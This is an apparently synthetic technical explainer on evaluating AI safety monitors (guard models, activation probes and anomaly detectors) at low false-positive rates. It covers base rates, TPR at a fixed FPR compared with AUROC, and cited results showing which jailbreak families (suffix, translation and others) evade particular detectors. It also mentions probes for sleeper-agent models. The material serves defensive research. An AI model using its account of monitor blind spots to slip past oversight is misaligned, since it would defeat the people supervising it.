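# Evaluating anomaly detectors for AI monitoring at low false-positive rates and under distribution shift

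## How a monitor turns scores into alarms

A monitor is a detector that watches a deployed AI system. It reads users' requests, the system's answers or actions, or the numbers the system computes internally, and scores each case by how suspicious it looks. When a score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Developers also train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this defence brittle and treats the monitor as a separate layer outside it.

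Almost all traffic to a public service is harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless cases produces a great many false alarms. Each one either takes up a reviewer's time or denies a user an answer to a legitimate question. A monitor is useful only if it catches harmful cases without raising more false alarms than its operator can accept.

### From request to alarm

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Claude writes an answer, a small classifier reads its activations, the numbers Claude computes to produce each word, and keeps a running score. In most exchanges the score stays under a threshold and the monitor takes no further action. If the score goes over, the exchange passes to a larger classifier,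 a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The monitor then combines the two classifiers' scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

Anthropic ran this monitor from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The small classifier sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger one, and the whole system marked 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, or about one in a hundred of the first-stage alarms. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one uses only some computing time and no user notices it.

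Monitors differ in how a score triggers an alarm and in what the alarm does. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a classifier scores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as one score passes the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a small classifier with two thresholds. A score at or below the lower threshold lets the request through, a score at or above the upper one flags it, and a language model decides the cases in between. Handing over about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the small classifier or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. For agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists three possible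 consequences of an alarm: stopping the task, escalating the request or calling in a human.

### Three kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. Some operators give a general model a written policy and ask for a verdict. Others train a model on labelled examples, as Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) did at Meta in *Llama Guard*. In-house experts labelled 13,997 prompts and responses using six categories of harm, and the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three quarters of them. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to this first word is the score.

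An activation probe also learns from labelled examples, but its input is the monitored model's internal activations rather than the text. It can be as simple as a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed, so they need little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

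Anomaly detectors need no examples of harm. Their developers give them a reference set of normal cases, and the score measures how far a new case lies from that set. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with guard models, which assess whether a conversation is safe rather than whether it resembles earlier ones. One of the paper's detectors uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance of a case's activations from the centre of the reference cases, scaled by how widely those cases spread in each direction.

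This division is older than language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an August 2000 article on computer security, Axelsson contrasted anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect, with signature detection, which looks for patterns of behaviour prohibited in advance. Signature detection is meant to catch known attacks quickly but tends to miss unknown ones. Anomaly detection is meant to catch novel attacks, but many unusual events are harmless, in AI systems as well as in computer networks.

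### Rates, precision and the ROC curve

All three kinds of monitor end in a score and a threshold, so the same counts describe them. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor that flags nine of the ten along with 1% of the harmless requests. In round numbers, a day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
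| Harmless | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 10,009 | 989,991 | 1,000,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 10,000 out of 999,990, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, in this case 9 out of 10,009, or about 0.09%. TPR and FPR each use one row of the table, but precision uses a column, which combines both rows, so it also depends on how many harmful and harmless cases are in the traffic.

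Each threshold gives the monitor one FPR and one TPR, and the pair at the current threshold is its operating point. If the operator lowers the threshold, the monitor flags more harmful and harmless cases, so both rates rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds, from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these points. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is the usual one-number summary of a detector, but most of the area lies over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.1% can use only the leftmost thousandth of the plot.

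### Setting the threshold

The operator starts from a false-positive budget, the FPR that the monitor may have on harmless traffic, written α. The threshold then comes from a calibration set of harmless cases. The operator scores all n of them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the (1 − α) quantile:

threshold = the score in position ⌈(1 − α) · n⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up

The monitor flags any case that scores strictly above this value. With 10,000 calibration cases and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the 9,990th-lowest score, and ten harmless cases lie above it. Feng and colleagues use the same rule with a budget of 1%. Their benchmark holds 2,160 safe conversations drawn from the same source as the training data, so about 21 lie above the threshold.

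This calculation uses no harmful cases. The operator fixes the FPR first, then measures the TPR at the resulting threshold on a separate set of harmful cases. Coarse scores make the rule harder to apply. If a monitor can only return whole numbers from 1 to 10, many cases share a score, and moving the threshold by one point may take the FPR from well under the budget to well over it. Pramod and colleagues, whose monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, average several ratings of each case, which gives a finer scale.

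The threshold can be relied on to keep the false-positive rate (FPR) near α only while live harmless traffic resembles the calibration set. Even a harmless change, such as traffic in a new language, can make the realized FPR, the share of harmless traffic the monitor actually flags, differ considerably from α.

### Why most alarms are false

In the example, even an FPR of 1% gives about 10,000 false alarms a day for 9 catches. An FPR of 0.1% gives about 1,000 false alarms for the same 9 catches if the TPR stays at 0.9 at the higher threshold, which is an optimistic assumption. Precision depends only on the TPR, the FPR and the prevalence π, which is the share of cases that are harmful.

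precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

With π at 10 in a million and a TPR of 0.9, precision is about 0.09% at an FPR of 1%, 0.9% at 0.1% and 8% at 0.01%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the FPR has to fall to about 9 in a million. Raising the TPR hardly helps, because at an FPR of 1%, catching all ten harmful requests a day instead of nine would add one genuine alarm to the 10,000 false ones.

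Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to detecting break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so that π is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that never misses needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If the TPR drops to 0.7, precision falls only to 58%, but if the FPR instead rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson acknowledged inventing the traffic figures, but the conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor depends only on intrusions being rare.

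Tests of detectors for AI agents show the same effect at much higher prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports results for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, which many readers would consider good. At an attack rate of 2%, two thousand times the prevalence in the example above, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every genuine one. The choice of threshold explains much of this. Abbasi and colleagues set it to catch 80% of the attacks in the detector's training data without limiting the FPR, and the precision implies an FPR of about a quarter of the TPR. A stricter threshold would have missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, but the size of either change can't be calculated from the AUROC alone.

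Published tests rarely reveal this problem because harm is far more common in their test sets than in real traffic. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied the share. Precision measured on such a set does not carry over to real traffic. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed FPR instead of the F1 score, an average of precision and recall.

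### Choosing the false-positive budget

When people review the alarms, the FPR budget depends on how many alarms they can read. If an operator receives N requests a day and its staff can read R alarms a day, the budget is about R/N. Twenty reviewers who each handle 50 alarms a day can read 1,000, so the budget for a service with 1,000,000 requests a day is 0.1%. Pramod and colleagues also treat the budget as a fixed amount of auditing, and look for the monitor that catches the most harm within it. They set α at 10%, which may be adequate for comparing monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts but would produce 100,000 false alarms a day on the service in the example.

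Reviewers may be able to handle fewer alarms than their nominal capacity suggests. Axelsson's installation had a single security officer, who also had other duties. With a ceiling of 100 false alarms a day, that officer would have seen at most two genuine alarms among the hundred. Axelsson expected anyone in that position to start ignoring the alarms. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to cite, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. If that holds for AI monitoring, the monitor's operator needs a lower FPR than the division gives, or a second automatic check that removes most of the false alarms before a person sees them.

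When an alarm blocks the request outright, the budget depends on how the operator weighs refusing a legitimate user against missing an attack, rather than on staff time. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of three error rates: the FPR on ordinary traffic (weight 50), the share of attacks missed (weight 5), and the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks (weight 2). Although the FPR on ordinary traffic has the largest weight, one missed attack counts far more than one false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, then per million requests one percentage point of FPR is about 10,000 false alarms, while one percentage point of misses is a tenth of an attack. Even with the FPR weighted ten times as heavily, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.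 The FPR also depends on which harmless requests are measured. On the test data, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security questions.

An FPR also depends on the unit being counted. Gao points out that false alarms burden operators per task, whereas evaluations often count rows of a data set, such as single messages. If a monitor scores a harmless task at ten points, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the scores depend on one another, that chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. By the same formula, a per-message FPR of 0.1% becomes almost 5% for an agent's task with fifty messages.

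Thresholds set to meet a budget on public data led to fewer refusals than budgeted on Anthropic's live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. On Anthropic's production traffic, a pair of previous-generation classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, refused 0.073%, and a single classifier that reads each answer together with its request refused 0.038%. A two-stage cascade, whose second stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone, refused 0.036%, and the system that begins with a probe refused 0.050%. These rates include correct refusals, but if harm is as rare as in the example above, about 98% of the refusals at a rate of 0.05% are mistaken. Another service that set its thresholds on WildChat might exceed its budget.

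A year earlier, Sharma and colleagues had reported that their system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. On a million requests a day, that is 3,800 extra refusals, compared with 500 at a rate of 0.05%. The new design does not account for all of the difference, since the version of the previous-generation pair that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison already had a rate of 0.073%. The final system did not have the lowest refusal rate of the four, but it needed about an eighth of the extra computing of the two-stage cascade, and the testers whom Anthropic paid to attack it found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than in any of the others. With all four systems under 0.1%, computing needs and robustness seem to have mattered more than reducing refusals by a further hundredth of a percentage point.

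## The share of harmful cases caught at a fixed false-positive rate

Once an operator has set a maximum false-positive rate, the monitor should be judged by the share of harmful cases it catches at that limit. If the limit is 1%, for example, researchers write this share as TPR at 1% FPR. Many evaluations report AUROC instead, but a detector with a higher AUROC can catch a smaller share of harmful cases at the operator's limit.

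### What AUROC averages

No threshold appears in the definition of AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one, but the number is also an average over thresholds. Pick the harmless case first and put the threshold at its score. The chance that a random harmful case scores above it is then the TPR at that threshold. The harmless case is equally likely to come from anywhere in the ordering of harmless cases, so the FPR at that threshold is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging over many such draws gives the mean TPR over all false-positive rates:

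AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df, where f is the FPR

This average weights every false-positive rate equally, so rates up to 1% get one hundredth of the total weight. Rates above 50%, at which a monitor would flag most of its harmless traffic, get half.

A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and be useless to an operator with a small budget. Suppose it catches nothing until the FPR reaches 1% and everything after that. Its AUROC is 0.99. More generally, if the TPR at budget α is β, the ROC curve can't be higher than β to the left of α or higher than 1 to the right of it, so

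AUROC ≤ α · β + (1 − α), and therefore β ≥ (AUROC − 1 + α) / α

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may catch no harmful cases, while one with an AUROC of 0.995 must catch at least half. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only an AUROC above 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches any. Most detectors do better than these minimums, but how much better depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which the AUROC doesn't determine.

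### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75

Two hypothetical detectors show how much the shape of the ROC curve matters. The first scores half of the attacks above every harmless case, and its scores for the other half follow the same distribution as its scores for harmless cases. An attack from the second half therefore outscores a harmless case half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. At an FPR of 1%, the detector catches all of the first half and 1% of the second, so its TPR is 0.505.

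The second detector's scores give weak evidence about every attack. They follow two normal distributions of equal variance, with the harmful mean d standard deviations above the harmless one. The difference between a harmful score and a harmless score is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 requires a d of about 0.954. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold must be 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless mean, which is 1.372 above the harmful mean. Only about 8.5% of harmful cases score that high.

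| FPR | TPR, first detector | TPR, second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.085 |
| 10% | 0.550 | 0.372 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.830 |

On the service with 1,000,000 requests and ten attacks a day, both detectors raise about 10,000 false alarms a day at an FPR of 1%. The first catches five attacks a day and the second fewer than one. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first still catches five a day, while the second catches about one every six days. The second detector catches more attacks than the first only when the FPR exceeds about 27%, or about 270,000 false alarms a day.

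### From privacy attacks to alignment research

Computer security researchers have long designed detectors around low false-positive rates. Reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR spread through machine learning via privacy research, particularly on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the data are medical records, a correct answer is already a breach of privacy. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that papers on these attacks reported accuracy, precision and recall for the members but left out the false-alarm rate, which was often high. They thought the high false-alarm rate made the attacks impractical, since most records are not in the training set.

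In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing average measures with the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They compared two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Only the first exposes anyone, yet both have the same average accuracy, and the first attack's AUROC is barely above that of random guessing.

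They then showed the same problem in an existing attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. It was right about all of the 1% it rated least likely to be members. A monitor with the same problem would confidently recognise the most obviously harmless requests, which would raise its AUROC without catching any attacks.

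Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, the rates from 0.001% to 0.1% fill two fifths of the width, compared with about a thousandth on a linear axis. They preferred TPR and FPR to precision and recall because precision depends on the share of members in the population, which is often unknown. Five years later, *LeakBoost* (2026) described focusing on low false-positive rates as the convention in membership inference research and gave AUROC only as a supplement.

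The same proposal reached alignment research through a discussion of activation probes. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) reported AUROCs above 99% for Anthropic's probes, which predict when a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave in certain circumstances, is about to do so. On LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers, a reader with a background in privacy research asked that anyone presenting a detector of misalignment report its TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and plot the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. MacDiarmid replied with the figures (*All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*). The TPR was 96.8% at an FPR of 5%, 89.5% at 1% and 25.6% at 0.1%. The probes were therefore very good for an operator who could accept one false alarm per hundred harmless cases, but at one per thousand they missed about three quarters of the misbehaviour.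 This drop could not be inferred from an AUROC above 99%.

Work on detecting AI-written text has also adopted this measure. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, uses TPR at 1% FPR as its main measure because a false accusation of using AI can do a writer real harm. Some of the detectors it tests have a respectable AUROC but almost no recall at that rate. Research on out-of-distribution detection, the field concerned with recognising inputs unlike the training data, often reports the reverse measure, the FPR at a TPR of 95%. A detector set to catch that much usually raises more false alarms than an operator with a fixed budget can handle.

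The choice of measure can change which guard model design looks better. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to label text safe or unsafe. They ran it on nine safety test sets, with and without written reasoning before the label. Reasoning improved accuracy. At the default threshold, the reasoning version was right 80.6% of the time and caught 76.9% of the harmful cases, but it also flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, set for an FPR of 1%, it caught only 13.8% of the harmful cases, while the version that answered directly caught 40.0%.

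They attribute this to reasoning pushing the scores towards 0 or 1, whether or not the verdict is right. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. These confident mistakes score as high as the real detections, so no threshold can separate them. At the default threshold they lower accuracy by only a few points, but at an FPR of 1% they account for all the false positives allowed.

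Gao found a milder conflict between AUROC and TPR in a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training the probe to rank well at FPRs up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its TPR at a 10% FPR budget from 0.778 to 0.811, with fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence for the training method because Gao had already seen the test results. A version aimed at a 5% budget also lowered the TPR, from 0.719 to 0.574. The result does show that a developer who picks the probe with the highest AUROC may not get the highest TPR at their FPR budget.

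### Four detectors on twelve families of jailbreak

The broadest comparison of the two measures for AI monitoring comes from Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*. They studied the detection of jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Their four main detectors all use signals from inside the monitored model:

- MTK locates a prompt's activations among 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, at successive layers of the model. It then scores how unusual the resulting pattern is.
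- GradSafe uses gradients, the adjustments that a training step on the prompt would make to the model's weights, and compares them with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks in the activations for signs associated with refusal.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, which Tehabsim and colleagues trained on the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses.

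They added a perplexity detector, which uses only the text, as a baseline. They ran all five detectors on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, which are open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

The attacks came from twelve published families, including suffix attacks, translations into another language, persuasive paraphrases and jailbreaks collected from real users. Most families contained 500 prompts, though the smallest had 19. Nobody had tuned these prompts against the detectors, so an attacker who did would probably evade detection more often. Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on about 1,000 harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, because thresholds set on tidier collections did not keep the FPR at its target on real traffic. They then measured the TPR for each family and the realized FPR on a separate set of harmless user prompts, at target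 FPRs of 1% and 5%.

Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by the TPR at a 1% budget, both averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 / 0.125 | 0.962 / 0.174 | 0.943 / 0.160 | 0.912 / 0.369 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 / 0.220 | 0.947 / 0.200 | 0.786 / 0.178 | 0.806 / 0.213 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 / 0.079 | 0.591 / 0.012 | 0.626 / 0.008 | 0.930 / 0.268 |
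| Linear probe | 0.950 / 0.363 | 0.938 / 0.416 | 0.881 / 0.286 | 0.889 / 0.188 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 / 0.171 | 0.595 / 0.160 | 0.588 / 0.123 | 0.521 / 0.085 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest mean TPR of any internal detector, 0.416. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, but its mean TPR at that false-positive rate was only 0.174. A developer who chose between the two by AUROC would have picked MTK and caught fewer than half as many attacks as with the probe. At a 5% false-positive rate, MTK caught more than the probe (0.742 against 0.683), so the better detector depends on the false-positive rate the operator can accept.

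On Llama 2, the perplexity detector had an AUROC of 0.574, not far above random guessing, but it caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate than MTK, which had an AUROC of 0.935. It resembles the first of the two invented detectors. It caught every prompt in one suffix family, whose text is highly improbable, but did much worse on fluent attacks. That family alone accounts for about half of its mean TPR of 0.171. Discarding the perplexity detector because of its AUROC would have removed the only one of the five that reliably caught that family on Llama 2 at this false-positive rate.

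The table does not reliably show which published detector is best, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models. The realized FPRs also varied around the budget. MTK's TPR of 0.369 on Vicuna came at a realized FPR of 2%, twice the budget, while the probe's 0.416 on Llama 3 came at 0.4%. These differences are too small to explain a gap between an AUROC above 0.9 and a TPR below 0.2.

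### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

A mean over twelve families can conceal a family that the detector hardly ever catches. For MTK at a 5% budget, a selection of the families looks like this, again with the AUROC first and the TPR second:

| Model | Suffix (one family) | Translation | Evolved templates | Request decomposition | Collected from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
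| Llama 2 | 0.942 / 0.114 | 0.902 / 0.034 | 0.969 / 0.936 | 0.922 / 0.584 | 0.981 / 0.963 |
| Llama 3 | 0.918 / 0.002 | 0.975 / 0.752 | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.960 / 0.862 | 0.982 / 0.938 |
| Mistral | 0.981 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.688 | 0.925 / 0.108 | 0.928 / 0.124 | 0.985 / 0.938 |
| Vicuna | 0.850 / 0.026 | 0.866 / 0.108 | 0.961 / 0.744 | 0.957 / 0.788 | 0.936 / 0.725 |

On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the suffix family but caught only one of the family's 500 prompts. If the scores had followed two normal distributions of equal variance, that AUROC would have corresponded to a TPR of about 0.63 at an FPR of 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same comparison and concluded that where the family's scores fall and how tightly they cluster matter as well as the overall ranking.

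If every prompt in a family had exactly the same score, and that score were higher than 91.8% of harmless scores, the AUROC would be 0.918. The TPR would be zero at any FPR below 8.2% and 100% at any FPR above it. The suffix family comes close to this because its prompts share a single underlying request and so get similar scores. This lack of variety doesn't fully explain the low TPR, because when Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests, the TPR on Llama 3 was still only 0.007.

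All four internal detectors caught less than 1% of the suffix family on Llama 3 at the 5% budget, but they failed in two different ways. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 for the family, so its scores barely distinguished these attacks from harmless prompts. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090, so it nearly always scored the attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure. No sensible threshold would help, so the developer has to change the scores themselves, for example by training the probe on more kinds of attack. The probe had ranked its own reference prompts well in cross-validation, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

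MTK's result is an operating-point failure, because the attacks score above most harmless prompts but below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch them but also flag more harmless prompts. If about 8% of harmless prompts score higher than the attacks, the operator has to accept an FPR of roughly 8%, or 80,000 false alarms a day on the example service. For some families, the TPR rises from near 0% to near 100% within a few percentage points of FPR, so a slightly different calibration set can change the result greatly.

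Internal detectors often had a high AUROC but a low TPR at a 5% false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts where the AUROC was 0.85 or more and the TPR was below 0.20. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one such family. Nine still did when the suffix family was excluded, and in eight of those nine, the translation family met the criteria.

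Part of the gap between AUROC and TPR can also come from how an evaluator sets the threshold or counts the cases. Gao reports a probe for hijacked agents with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a 5% budget. But the AUROC compares single attempts at a task, while the TPR counts cases of ten attempts each. Gao had also set the threshold cautiously from 100 calibration cases, and the probe flagged none of the 75 harmless test cases, so its FPR was well under 5% and a looser threshold might have caught some harmful cases. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 had a TPR of 0.642 at a 5% budget, but its realized FPR was 0.7%. Without the realized FPR beside each TPR, readers will compare detectors at different points on their ROC curves.

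### Which harmful cases the average covers

TPR at a fixed FPR removes the average over thresholds, but it is still an average over the harmful cases that the evaluator collected. If family k makes up a share wₖ of the test set, then

TPR = w₁ · TPR₁ + w₂ · TPR₂ + … + wₖ · TPRₖ

The evaluator chooses how to weight the attack families in a mean TPR, even if not deliberately. Tehabsim and colleagues weight each family equally, so 19 persuasive paraphrases count as much as 500 translations. This gives MTK a mean TPR of 0.570 on Llama 2 at a 5% false-positive budget. Weighting every prompt equally lowers it to about 0.51. Attackers have every reason to use whatever gets through, and if they used only the suffix family, the TPR would be 0.114. An operator who expects attackers to learn should therefore rely more on the TPR for the worst family than on the mean.

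A prompt in a harmful test set may do no harm, because the monitored model may refuse it or give a useless answer. Flagging such a prompt prevents little harm. Tehabsim and colleagues count a detection whenever a detector flags an attack prompt, regardless of how the model would have replied. They checked 40 replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

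Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately for the requests that the monitored model answers. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and put each into three wordings with the same intent. Each version was sent eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Language models judged the replies, and two human annotators confirmed that the labels were accurate. Seven monitors scored the requests: four guard models, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat.

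In all three wordings, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. The table shows the wording the model answered most often, 340 times out of 647.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
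| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.8 |

The attention probe, which learns which words of the request to weigh most, has the highest recall on refused requests but a recall of only 0.22 on answered ones. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard has a lower AUROC than either probe but catches more than twice as many of the answered requests. Its ratio is 1.1 in this wording (confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3), so the gap between its recall on refused and answered requests may be negligible, but the ratio is 2.0 in the second wording.

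Standard recall, computed over the whole test set, mostly reflects refused requests when the model refuses most of the set. In the second wording, the model answered only 71 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all 647, but only 35% of the 71 that the model answered. In the benchmarks' original wording, the model answered 60 requests, or 9.3%, so more than nine tenths of the requests counted in standard recall would be ones the model refused.

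Karne examined 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. Two automatic graders compared the answers with what the request had originally asked for, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful. The answered requests therefore do not seem to be simply milder ones that the model and the monitors were right to let pass. The gap also persisted at looser thresholds. Across the four guard models, the mean ratio fell from 3.5 at an FPR of 0.1% to 1.7 at 10%, a rate that few operators could tolerate.

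Karne holds that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing, which is true if the monitor's only job is to block harmful answers. An operator who also uses alarms to find accounts that keep attempting misuse would want to know about refused requests too, and for that purpose ordinary recall is the relevant measure. The results cover single requests in English. The main results also hold for a second model, Qwen3 32B, but recall on answered requests depends on both the monitor and the model, so an operator who changes the model has to measure it again. Karne estimates that this takes a few thousand samples and a judge, which is little compared with what building a monitor takes.

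### What AUROC is still good for

The developer of a detector often doesn't know how much traffic its users will be able to review. One operator may be able to review 10% and another 0.01%, and the TPR at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't measure how well the detector would work for either. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) sorts measures by whether the threshold is known. It groups AUROC with the measures for uncertain thresholds, and groups precision and recall for the K highest-scoring cases with the measures for a fixed number of alarms. By that scheme, AUROC suits early research, when developers are comparing many scores and no one has chosen a threshold.

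Replacing AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when harmful cases are rare is less of an improvement than is often assumed. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the usual argument for the switch and reports, from a literature review aided by a language model, that many papers have relied on that argument improperly. AUROC gives equal weight to improvements anywhere in the ranking, which is a fault in a measure of what an operator will catch at an FPR of 0.1% but reasonable in a general measure of ranking. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on the share of harmful cases in the test set, so researchers can compare it across benchmarks where that share differs, provided the cases themselves are similar.

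Reporting AUROC next to the TPR for each family also separates the two kinds of failure. A TPR of 0.002 can occur with an AUROC of 0.586 or 0.918. In the first case the detector needs a new score, but in the second it may only need the operator to allow more false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR for each family at a strict budget as the main result, with AUROC as the complement.

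AUROC also varies less on small test sets because every harmless prompt contributes to it. With 500 harmless prompts, only five score above the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, so replacing two or three of them can change the threshold and the TPR considerably.

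## Areas and other summaries restricted to low false-positive rates

TPR at a fixed FPR describes one point on the ROC curve. Several other measures summarise performance over a range of low false-positive rates, or combine the error rates with an assumption about how common or how serious the errors are.

### Three versions of the partial area

The partial area under the ROC curve (pAUC) is the ordinary area cut off at a maximum false-positive rate α:

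pAUC = ∫₀^α TPR(f) df, where f is the FPR

McClish introduced the partial area under the ROC curve in 1989 for medical tests. It is the area between false-positive rates of 0 and α. A perfect detector has a TPR of 1 throughout this range, so its area is α. A detector that catches nothing has an area of 0, and random guessing gives α²/2. At an α of 1%, even a perfect detector has a raw area of only 0.01, so most evaluators rescale the area in one of two ways.

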